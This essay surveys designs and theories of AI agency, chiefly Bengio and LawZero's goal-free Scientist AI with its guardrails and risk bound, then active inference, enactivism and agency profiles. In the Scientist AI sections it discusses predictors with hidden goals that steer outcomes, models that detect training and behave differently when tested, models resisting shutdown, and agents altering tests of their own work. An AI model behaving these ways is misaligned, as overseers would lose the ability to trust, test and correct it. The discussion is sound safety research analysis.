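- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

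Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act) to escape human control, so eliminating any one of them would prevent most such risks. Their proposed design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but is meant to eliminate goal-directedness. It also restricts the affordances to reporting probabilities, in case some goal-directedness remains.

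The system has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect and weights each one by how well it fits the data and how short its description is. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories.

Suppose somebody asks whether the blocked corridor will be open tomorrow. One theory, with a weight of 0.6, is that cleaners put up the barrier, which makes an open corridor 90% likely. The other, with a weight of 0.4, is that the roof is under repair, which makes it 5% likely. The answer is the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%. A network trained in the ordinary way might use only the first theory and answer 90%, but neither answer reflects a preference for an open corridor.

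### Keeping goals out of the predictor

Most of the text available for training comes from people with goals, and a model that learns to continue such text may learn to imitate those goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes converting the text before training. Measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs become statements of fact. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what and when. If the caretaker writes "the corridor is closed", the data contain only the fact that he wrote it, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. The predictor should likewise treat a sentence such as "I must not be switched off" as evidence about its writer, and explain it rather than repeat it.

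A predictor could also acquire a goal from being rewarded for accuracy. *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. The paper comes from LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. To prevent the problem, LawZero proposes *consequence-invariant* training, in which the effects of the predictor's answers must not influence its training. The predictor learns from fixed data, so it cannot improve its score by changing the world. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks.

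Bengio and colleagues illustrate the requirement with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. If a forecast gives a move to the right a probability between 25% and 75%, publishing it makes that the true probability. A predictor with the goal of moving the marker to +5 could announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, and the marker would drift towards +5. A fully consequence-invariant predictor could not do this, because it would have to treat left and right as mirror images. If it favoured a move to the right at −3, it would have to favour a move to the left equally at +3. The requirement therefore rules out many hidden goals, but not all of them. The predictor could still steer the marker towards zero, because pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical.

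The 2025 plan includes two further measures. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue anything over time. Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, so that the answer cannot influence the event it predicts.

The 2026 paper adds a mathematical bound. It concerns predictors that would cause a specified kind of harm even with a safety filter in place. At any point in training,

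$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Here R is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any level of error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction at a given level. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies that by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 10,000.

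R may be small because serious harm would require many false predictions that all support the same plan, and random errors rarely line up this way. C may also be small, because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that would favour such a pattern. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the second by checking whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, can be used to distinguish dangerous predictors from others with the same error. If they can, C may be large.

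### What LawZero has built

LawZero had not announced a trained Scientist AI by late 2026. The 2026 paper states what the text conversion must achieve but does not provide a complete method for it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first will be a guardrail, a filter that estimates the risk that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

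A working guardrail would not necessarily show that the full design works. The 2025 plan was to make the first guardrail by adapting an existing language model, already trained on human text in the ordinary way. The 2026 argument applies only to a predictor trained from scratch, although Bengio and colleagues think experiments with adapted language models could provide some evidence for the approach.

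The experiments on LawZero's research page also used existing language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence of a text, then asked them which sentence it was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is commonly used in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. If so, a part that had acquired a hidden goal might behave differently in training and in use, which would make tests during training less informative.

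### Ulterior motives in a planner

A strong artificial planner might have something like a consultant's conflict of interest. Training that selects for effective plans could give it a goal of its own, which would then distort its advice. The problem would be in the planner itself, so changing other parts of the system would not fix it. For example, if a route planner favours routes that make people depend on it, replacing the code that drives the wheels will not help.

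Planning does not seem to require such motives. A homeowner can work out how to break into her own house so that she can fit better locks, without wanting to rob it. A planner may also have biases that are not motives. For example, a friend who would never suggest anything illegal gives a limited range of advice but is not pursuing a hidden aim. It is harder to tell whether developers can train a strong general planner without accidentally giving it an aim.

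Some evidence suggests that training can do this. The CoinRun agent learned a different goal from the one its designers had rewarded, and the Sokoban agent developed something like a plan without a built-in planner. Bengio and colleagues also cite Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who found that some leading language models resisted being shut down when a task was incomplete. But these systems learned from rewards or from both human text and rewards, which are the methods that Scientist AI is meant to avoid. The results show that the danger is real for planners trained in the usual way, and leave open whether a consequence-invariant predictor would have the same problem.

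*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises a difficulty more relevant to the proposal. It distinguishes a true answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches what the agent believes. Rewarding true answers during training may still produce an agent that is dishonest in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose engineers train two systems on corridors they can inspect. One always reports its best estimate, while the other reports whatever it expects the engineers to confirm. Both give the same answers in training, but they may differ about a corridor that nobody can inspect.

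Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor must explain its answers through statements in ordinary language and assign a probability to each statement. A false conclusion supported by plausible steps would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They concede that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network could contain beliefs that it cannot put into words. They then rely on the bound, which is supposed to make a coordinated pattern of false answers very unlikely whatever its cause. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether this kind of training would produce an agent with something to hide. An experiment on a trained predictor could provide evidence on this, but it would have to include cases where the researchers know the truth and the predictor has no sign that they do.

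### Deciding what to find out

Another objection is that situational awareness cannot be separated from goals as cleanly as the four-part scheme suggests. The world contains far more facts than any system can use, and only a goal makes some of them relevant. A system often has to act to find out the relevant ones, as when the delivery robot drives closer to see whether an obstacle is striped. The dual effect in control theory is an exact version of this point, and active inference, a theory in which acting and gathering information are a single process, makes it a general principle.

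Bengio and colleagues propose letting Scientist AI suggest experiments without giving it a practical goal. It would favour experiments with high *information gain*, meaning those expected to most reduce its uncertainty about competing theories. People would then decide whether to run them.

Somebody still has to specify that the robot should reduce its uncertainty about the obstacle, and that choice depends on the goal. With the building's usual 30% chance of a barrier, checking for stripes reduces this uncertainty by about 0.35 bits on average. Checking whether the light is on in a distant office reduces uncertainty by a full bit, if on and off are equally likely. The second check provides almost three times as much information, but it does not help deliver the parcel.

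This limits the division of labour but does not refute it. A user can supply the question while the predictor works out which observation would best answer it, just as a patient tells a doctor what hurts and the doctor chooses the tests. The arrangement works less well when the user does not know what to ask. For example, a user who never asked about wet floors might not learn that the east route was flooded.

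The objection applies to the predictor itself if it has to choose its own observations during training, as Branwen expected the most intelligent systems to do. Under the 2026 paper's proposal, a system may search databases or run programs, but only to improve its answer to the current question. Any learned component that selects these searches must be judged by how accurate the prediction is, not by its effect on the world. If developers instead trained the predictor on the results of its own actions, the safety argument would no longer apply.

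No experiment has yet compared a predictor under these restrictions with an agent free to explore, so it is unclear how much ability the predictor would lose. If Branwen is right, the loss could be large in fields where useful data do not exist until someone goes looking for them. It may be much smaller in fields with plentiful records.

### A predictor in a loop

Even a predictor with no goals at all can become the main part of an agent. Suppose a programmer connects one to the delivery robot with a short script:

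1. Send the predictor the latest camera image and the record of what has happened so far.
2. For each available action, ask how likely the parcel is to reach room 12 within five minutes if the robot takes that action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability, then return to the first step.

The predictor only answers questions, and it would work the same way if the script chose the lowest probability. The script contains a goal and supplies the memory that the predictor lacks, but it has no understanding of corridors. Together they form a robot that heads for its destination, goes around obstacles and keeps trying when a route fails. This objection is about the assembled system, and it would apply even if training had worked perfectly.

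Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking what to do and feeding back the results. They also warned that asking for a whole plan could bring back some of the dangers of a goal-directed system. A script that compares three listed actions can choose only among those three, but an open search for the fastest way to deliver the parcel may find a plan that nobody thought to forbid, such as setting off the fire alarm to clear the corridors.

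LawZero's main technical answer is to use the predictor as a guardrail. In its example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the system uses the predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause harm, compared with releasing nothing. If that estimate is 30%, the system withholds the figure. The same method can check a robot's proposed actions. In an agent of this kind, the goal and the safety rule are both in code that people can read, which is an advantage over a network that may have learned a goal in training.

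A long series of steps can be unsafe even if each step passes a check. The 2026 design measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the harm will happen. Suppose it blocks any answer that would raise the log-odds by 0.1 or more. Fifty answers that each raise them by 0.05 would all pass. If the increases added up, the total would be 2.5, which multiplies the odds by about 12. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole series, and its argument assumes that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail would stay within that limit. This assumption concerns the assembled system, and accurate predictions alone do not guarantee it.

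The proof also does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, misuse of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection. In its example, a program built to act proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and other, partly independent controls supplement that estimate. Evidence that the predictor is honest would not show that the program sends it the right queries or acts in line with its estimates.

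Current practice is good evidence that people will close the loop. Language models began as predictors of text, and by 2026 developers commonly ran them as agents inside a harness. This is the commercial pressure that Branwen described. Current practice is weaker evidence about what the loop does to a predictor without goals, because companies usually give these models further training that rewards particular results. If an agent built from such a model shows unwanted behaviour, the cause could be the model, the loop or both. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare a goal-free predictor with an ordinary language model of similar ability, running both in the same loop.

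## Does designing autonomous machines require an integrated account of agency?

A programmer who connects a goal-free predictor to a short script can describe each without mentioning the other. Some neuroscientists, biologists and philosophers think this part-by-part approach misdescribes agents. They favour an integrated account of agency, in which goals, interpretation and action are aspects of one process and can't be fully specified separately. The best-known integrated accounts are active inference and enactivism. Both began as theories of living things, so they could be right about organisms and still be of little use in designing machines.

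### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed active inference from the idea that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input. On this theory, an agent has one model of how its observations arise, and that model includes its preferences in the form of expectations. Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, give the example of a fish, for which being out of water is an unlikely state. When an observation doesn't match the prediction, the agent can revise its estimate of the situation (perception) or change the situation until the prediction comes true (action).

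To choose between plans, the agent gives each plan π a score called its *expected free energy* and takes the plan with the lowest score. For a single future observation, the usual formula is:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln P(o\mid C)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}\big(Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big)\big]$$

Q stands for the agent's predictions. Q(o | π) is the chance of observing o under the plan, and Q(s | π) is the chance of the hidden state s. C contains the preferences, and P(o | C) is the probability of o under those preferences. The part of the formula containing C is the goal-seeking term, which is low when the plan probably leads to preferred observations. The rest is the information-seeking term, in which D_KL measures how far an observation would shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. The minus sign gives a lower score to plans from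 which the agent should learn more.

Suppose the delivery robot puts the probability of a barrier at 40%. Its designer writes the preference for speed as an expectation of short delays, with each extra minute lowering the log probability by 1. The goal-seeking term is then the average delay in minutes, plus a constant that is the same for both plans. Waiting a minute reveals what the obstacle is, because a trolley will be gone by then and a barrier won't. That information amounts to 0.67 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

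| Plan | Average delay | Information gained | Score G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4.6 | 0.67 | 3.93 |
| Detour | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The robot waits, although the detour would be 0.6 minutes faster on average. What it learns by waiting can't help on this delivery, though it might help on the next. If the designer doubles the strength of the preference, so that each minute lowers the log probability by 2, the scores become 8.53 for waiting and 8 for the detour, and the robot takes the detour. The designer therefore has to decide how many minutes a piece of information is worth. A planner that just minimises expected delay values information only if it could change a later choice.

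The information-seeking term is most useful to an agent that can't plan far ahead. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a T-shaped maze in *Active Inference*. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which arm has the cheese. An agent that enters either arm stays there. If it looks only one step ahead, it can't foresee that the cue will lead it to the cheese, but it goes to the cue because the visit yields one bit of information. An ordinary planner would have to look two steps ahead to choose the cue.

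### Whether the preferences are still a separate part

In the formula, C appears only in the goal-seeking term. A designer who wants the robot to minimise distance can replace C without changing the belief update or the world model, just as they could replace a reward function. Wilson and colleagues defend this distinction between beliefs and preferences. They define beliefs as estimates of hidden states and preferences as a separate set of probabilities over observations, and present this as a formal version of the belief-desire model of action. Such an agent's goal can be replaced, so the agent isn't integrated in the strong sense.

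The separation is not completely clean, because the preferences concern observations rather than states. If the robot "expects" to see the number 12 on a door, and a new camera reports door signs in a different format, someone has to rewrite C even though the goal is the same. Wilson and colleagues also suggest having the agent seek information only about the kinds of observation it has preferences about. This would tie the parts together more closely, because the agent's goal would determine what evidence it gathered. The delivery robot, for example, would have no reason to check whether a light is on in a distant office.

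The version of active inference that Baltieri and Buckley describe for bodily movement is more tightly integrated. To raise an arm, the agent predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and simple reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. The prediction is both a forecast and a command. While the arm is still down, the agent must give little weight to the evidence that it is down. The philosopher Wanja Wiese argued in 2016 that such an agent acts by systematically misrepresenting its own situation. An engineer could not change this system's goal without also changing its estimate of its posture. Whether a robot's goal is separable therefore depends on which version of active inference it uses.

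Friston connects active inference to the free energy principle, a much broader claim that any system that persists as something distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were keeping its observations unsurprising. In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai published counterexamples to the original argument for this claim and showed that important steps in it needed unstated assumptions. Friston and colleagues have since reformulated the principle, but critics dispute how many real systems meet its conditions. A robot builder does not have to wait for this dispute to be settled, because expected free energy could be a good or bad way to choose routes whether or not the principle is true of everything that persists.

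### Goals that come from staying alive

Enactivists hold that goals arise from an organism's need to keep itself in existence. In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent:

- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it. A gliding bird meets this condition even though the wind supplies the energy, because the bird steers.
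- *Normativity*: the system regulates its activity according to norms.

They found that even very simple cell-like systems can meet all three. Such a system acts on its surroundings in ways that help sustain it, and this gives it a standard for success. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without food. It makes no sense to ask an engineer to keep the bacterium but replace that goal, because the goal and the body that pursues it depend on each other.

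The delivery robot seems to do something similar when it returns to its dock with a low battery. But an engineer chose the threshold, and a robot with a flat battery is still a robot and can be recharged later. Barandiaran and colleagues would also say that the robot lacks individuality, because it counts as one thing only by the standards of the people who built it and find it useful. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. But the regress stops if one kind of agent can distinguish itself. If people can do that, the argument doesn't settle whether a robot that people distinguish from its surroundings is also an agent.

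Other writers tie agency less closely to life. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that none of the three conditions mentions being alive, and uses them to assess systems made up of people and machines. On that approach, a delivery robot together with the staff who repair and recharge it might qualify as an agent even if the robot alone does not. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, drop self-maintenance but keep the integration. On their model, an agent's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned, what it can do and what its environment allows, and they change those factors in turn. Their main example is an animal such as a cat, which learns to enjoy pushing glasses off tables.

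These accounts differ on simple cases. Barandiaran and colleagues treat minimal cells as clear examples of agency, while van Lier and Muñoz-Gil doubt that a single-celled organism qualifies, because its reactions seem to depend on its kind rather than its individual history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude the Mars rover because people decide whether and how it explores. They grant that it does astonishing things by itself, so a machine can fail their test of agency and still do its job very well.

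Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, argues that separating cognition from an agent's situated relations with the world creates the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter without checking them all. A robot that finds a barrier should consider whether the lift is also closed, but not whether the barrier has changed the day of the week. An organism's needs make some facts matter to it from the start. Djedovic calls the problem an insuperable obstacle for a system detached from the world and expects artificial intelligence to do better if it starts from natural agency.

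The success of language models suggests that the difficulty is not "insuperable". Coding agents do not maintain themselves, yet they now write, merge and deploy software, which requires them to find the relevant parts of large projects. They may have learned what is relevant from text written by people, who do maintain themselves. Their ability would then depend on living agents, but the machines would not have to be living agents themselves. Djedovic's own account also gives interpretation some independence in complex agents, which respond to how they take the world to be, even when they are wrong.

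### Baltieri and Buckley's argument against modules

Baltieri and Buckley make the claim that organisms are integrated more exact. They criticize the theory of mind that the philosopher Susan Hurley called the "classical sandwich", in which cognition lies between perception and action. Following Jerry Fodor, they take a module to be a component with its own limited information and restricted access to the rest of the mind. Opponents of the classical sandwich often reply that perception and action constantly affect each other through the world. Baltieri and Buckley consider this reply too weak because, under the separation principle, a controller can be in constant feedback with its surroundings and still have independently designed halves. They therefore ask whether organisms meet the principle's assumptions.

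They conclude that organisms do not meet the assumptions. Bodies are nonlinear, for instance, and there is no direct evidence that natural disturbances follow bell curves. But they concede that most of the assumptions might hold approximately, in which case treating the mind as modular could remain useful. They therefore rest their case on the requirement that the estimator receive a copy of each motor command. They argue that this copy is either present or absent, "with no room for approximation". Neuroscientists agree that signals travel from motor to sensory areas of the brain but dispute whether those signals contain the command. Active inference does not use a copy of the motor command.

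However, the estimator's copy of each steering command can be inaccurate. Suppose the delivery robot is keeping to the middle of a corridor, and the copy has a random error with a tenth of the variance of the wheel slip. The estimator can treat this error as extra slip, and the variance of its position error rises only from 0.62 to 0.63. Even if the copying error has the same variance as the slip, the figure rises only to 0.73. In this example a bad copy makes a modular robot only somewhat worse, so their concession about approximate modularity seems to apply even to the one assumption they exempt from it.

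Baltieri and Buckley also call the assumptions necessary for separation. That is too strong, because Georgiou and Lindquist's proof covers some kinds of non-Gaussian noise. If an organism violates the assumptions, simple modules are not guaranteed to be optimal, but it might still have modules. The argument is weak for machines, because Baltieri and Buckley themselves accept that engineers can easily send the estimator a copy of the command. They also suggest that the division may suit engineering even if it does not suit the study of natural systems.

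### Agency as a profile

A middle position avoids asking whether agency is one thing or several modules, and scores each system on several dimensions. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five:

- *Goal-directedness*: seeking out certain states in many different situations and, at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes.
- *Autonomy*: starting to act without a prompt and, at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
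- *Efficacy*: affecting the world without a person as intermediary.
- *Planning*: making decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- *Intentionality*: acting for reasons that the system can examine and then endorse or reject.

Dung treats goal-directedness as the basic dimension of agency. A robot that moved at random might run unattended and knock things over, but Dung does not count it as an agent because its independence would serve no purpose. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another, so a system could in principle score high on any combination of them and low on the rest.

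Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and grade each from 0 to 5. Their generality scale runs from mastery of one task to every human cognitive task. They scored four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
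| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

According to Dung, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. So on these scores, Claude with tools has more agency than ChatGPT-3.5, but neither Claude nor the Waymo car has more than the other.

Profiles help people compare machines, but they leave out how the dimensions affect one another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that better reasoning can raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and that the same model can have a very different profile once developers connect it to tools. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), from which Dung took two of the five dimensions, says that its four characteristics increase agency "especially in combination", but gives no rule for combining them. Suppose engineers give the delivery robot an arm that can open doors,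 which raises its efficacy. If the robot follows the stored one-third rule, nothing else changes. If it has a planner, it can plan routes through doors it used to treat as walls, so it can make longer plans and go wrong in more ways. A profile made before the change would not show which would happen.

Dung's sense of independence is also weaker than design separability. It means that the idea of a highly autonomous machine with little planning ability is coherent, but an engineer might still be unable to adjust one feature of an actual machine without disturbing the other. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) vary autonomy while holding efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed. This is easy in written scenarios, but engineers have no such control over a jointly trained network.

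These profiles barely cover interpretation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include perceiving the environment in their definition of efficacy, but their scale grades only how much a system can change and in what kind of environment. Two otherwise identical delivery robots would get the same efficacy score even if one misidentified every trolley as a barrier. Researchers also disagree about which properties to include. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, but offers them only as a starting point. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency, so a program running unattended in the background can have more autonomy but less agency than one that acts through tools and asks for approval.

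### Building a machine that works

Engineers built the Remote Agent and V-JEPA 2's robot arm without an integrated theory of agency, and neither machine maintains itself.

Engineers need to find where one function depends on another, as when a robot has to move closer to see better. Active inference highlights these dependencies, and its information-seeking term is a convenient way to handle the robot's case, but control theory and belief-state planning describe them too. Sometimes the parts work better when engineers train them together, as in Physical Intelligence's household robot, though the company learned this by testing different arrangements, not from a theory of agency.

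Better evidence for the integrated approach would come from a robot that used active inference and outperformed a modular robot with the same sensors, training data and computing time. Wilson and colleagues' maze does not provide this evidence, because their agent has three actions and they set its beliefs by hand.

### Predicting and assuring its behaviour

Wilson and colleagues mainly propose active inference as a way to measure agency, so that regulators can match controls to it. Their measure is *empowerment*, the amount of control an agent has over its next observation:

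$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

I(A; O) is the mutual information between the agent's action and the observation that follows, which measures how much the choice of action determines what the agent observes. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

At the start of the maze, the agent can take three actions, but they offer only two distinguishable prospects. Going left and going right both offer an even chance of cheese or a shock, so they count as one action, and the agent's empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it enters an arm, every further action leads to the same observation and its empowerment is 0. If it visits the cue first, all three actions lead to different predictable results, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three states intermediate, zero and high agency. They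 conclude that physical barriers are the only controls that work on agents with zero agency, and that regulators must instead influence the preferences of highly empowered agents.

This measure has serious problems as a basis for regulation. An agent moves from intermediate to high agency just by walking to the cue, so the score reflects its situation and knowledge at one moment. The measure also leaves out the agent's preferences. A maze agent that preferred shocks would have the same empowerment as one that preferred cheese. Wilson and colleagues consider a version that includes preferences, but an agent that loves cheese always makes the same choice, so its score is always 0. The result also depends on how the programmer divides up the observations. In a standard version of the maze with 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. The conclusion about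 controls does not follow from the demonstration, since a locked door at the cue would stop the agent whatever its score.

Wilson and colleagues make a stronger case for explainability. An observer can inspect an active inference agent's beliefs, its preferences and the score it gives each plan, and use them to trace why it acted. If the agent does something unexpected, the cause must lie in its beliefs, its preferences or its model of the world, because the rule for choosing is fixed. But this advantage comes from having separate, labelled components, which belief-desire-intention programs already have. Wilson and colleagues also hope to apply their method to other AI systems. For a language model, they would first have to fit beliefs and preferences to its behaviour, and many different combinations of beliefs and preferences would fit equally well.

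Tests of behaviour avoid that step but can mislead in another way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari for how firmly a system holds a purpose. At level 0 the system has no representation of a goal and only reacts, at level 1 it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and at the top level it directs itself across contexts. The delivery robot with a compiled circuit would be at level 0, yet nobody could persuade it to change its route, so an inspector would be wrong to take its low score as a sign of weak persistence.

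To check that a particular machine is safe, then, engineers need to know how its parts work together, since checks on single parts or single steps can miss a danger. In discussing machines that seek power, Dung similarly argues that planning ability is more worrying in a system that also acts unprompted and without a human intermediary, and that a system without that independence may find ways to acquire it. Engineers can investigate such combinations without deciding whether the machine defines its own identity.

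### Assigning responsibility

Facal (2026) observes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing that they bear any moral responsibility. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within objectives that people programmed. A theory of agency matters for deciding whether a machine could deserve blame, or whether people could trust it enough to remove its fail-safes, which is why van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a clear threshold. For machines below any such threshold, the practical problem is deciding which people are responsible.

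Software engineers traditionally practise "separation of concerns", dividing a program so that each part deals with one matter. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, a paper on coding agents, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents, sorted the concerns into eight themes, and concluded that ethics cannot be a module of its own. A coding agent that adds a feature may also decide how long the program keeps personal data, or whether a new screen works for blind users. Because these look like technical details, a developer may approve the change without anyone having made those choices deliberately.

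The delivery robot shows why a separate ethics module could fail. Suppose its managers add a filter that forbids it to wait where it would block a wheelchair user. The camera software reports only "closed" or "not closed", so the filter lacks the information it needs. The camera team would have needed to consider wheelchair users when it decided what the software should report, but nobody asked it to.

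Cheong and colleagues draw five practical implications. A team should:

- list the choices that an agent must refer to a person;
- keep the agent's changes small enough for someone to review properly;
- back up written instructions with automatic checks where possible;
- watch for agents that alter the tests of their own work;
- record which agent and configuration produced each change, and who approved it.

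They warn that saying "the agent decided" does not identify an accountable person. They have not tested these recommendations with software teams. The philosophical papers mostly concern other kinds of agent, such as companions and negotiation chatbots.

Their argument is about where ethical choices arise in a project, so it does not imply that a machine's goals, interpretation and decisions must be inseparable. Several of the recommendations depend on keeping contributions separate. If the delivery robot blocks a wheelchair user, an investigator with access to separate modules and a log can check whether the camera missed the wheelchair, the filter failed or the managers left the case out of the goal. But a clear division can also leave a gap, because every team may have met its own specification without anyone having been asked to consider wheelchairs.

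*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes a similar risk in proposed networks of medical agents, where each agent's output becomes the next one's input and errors can accumulate. In one hypothetical case, different agents handle a patient's symptoms, scans and appointments. If the symptom agent records severe pain as mild and the scheduling agent then books a late appointment, a log can show where the mistake began. Before any patient used the network, the hospital would still need to assign someone to check what the scheduling agent does when the symptom agent is wrong.
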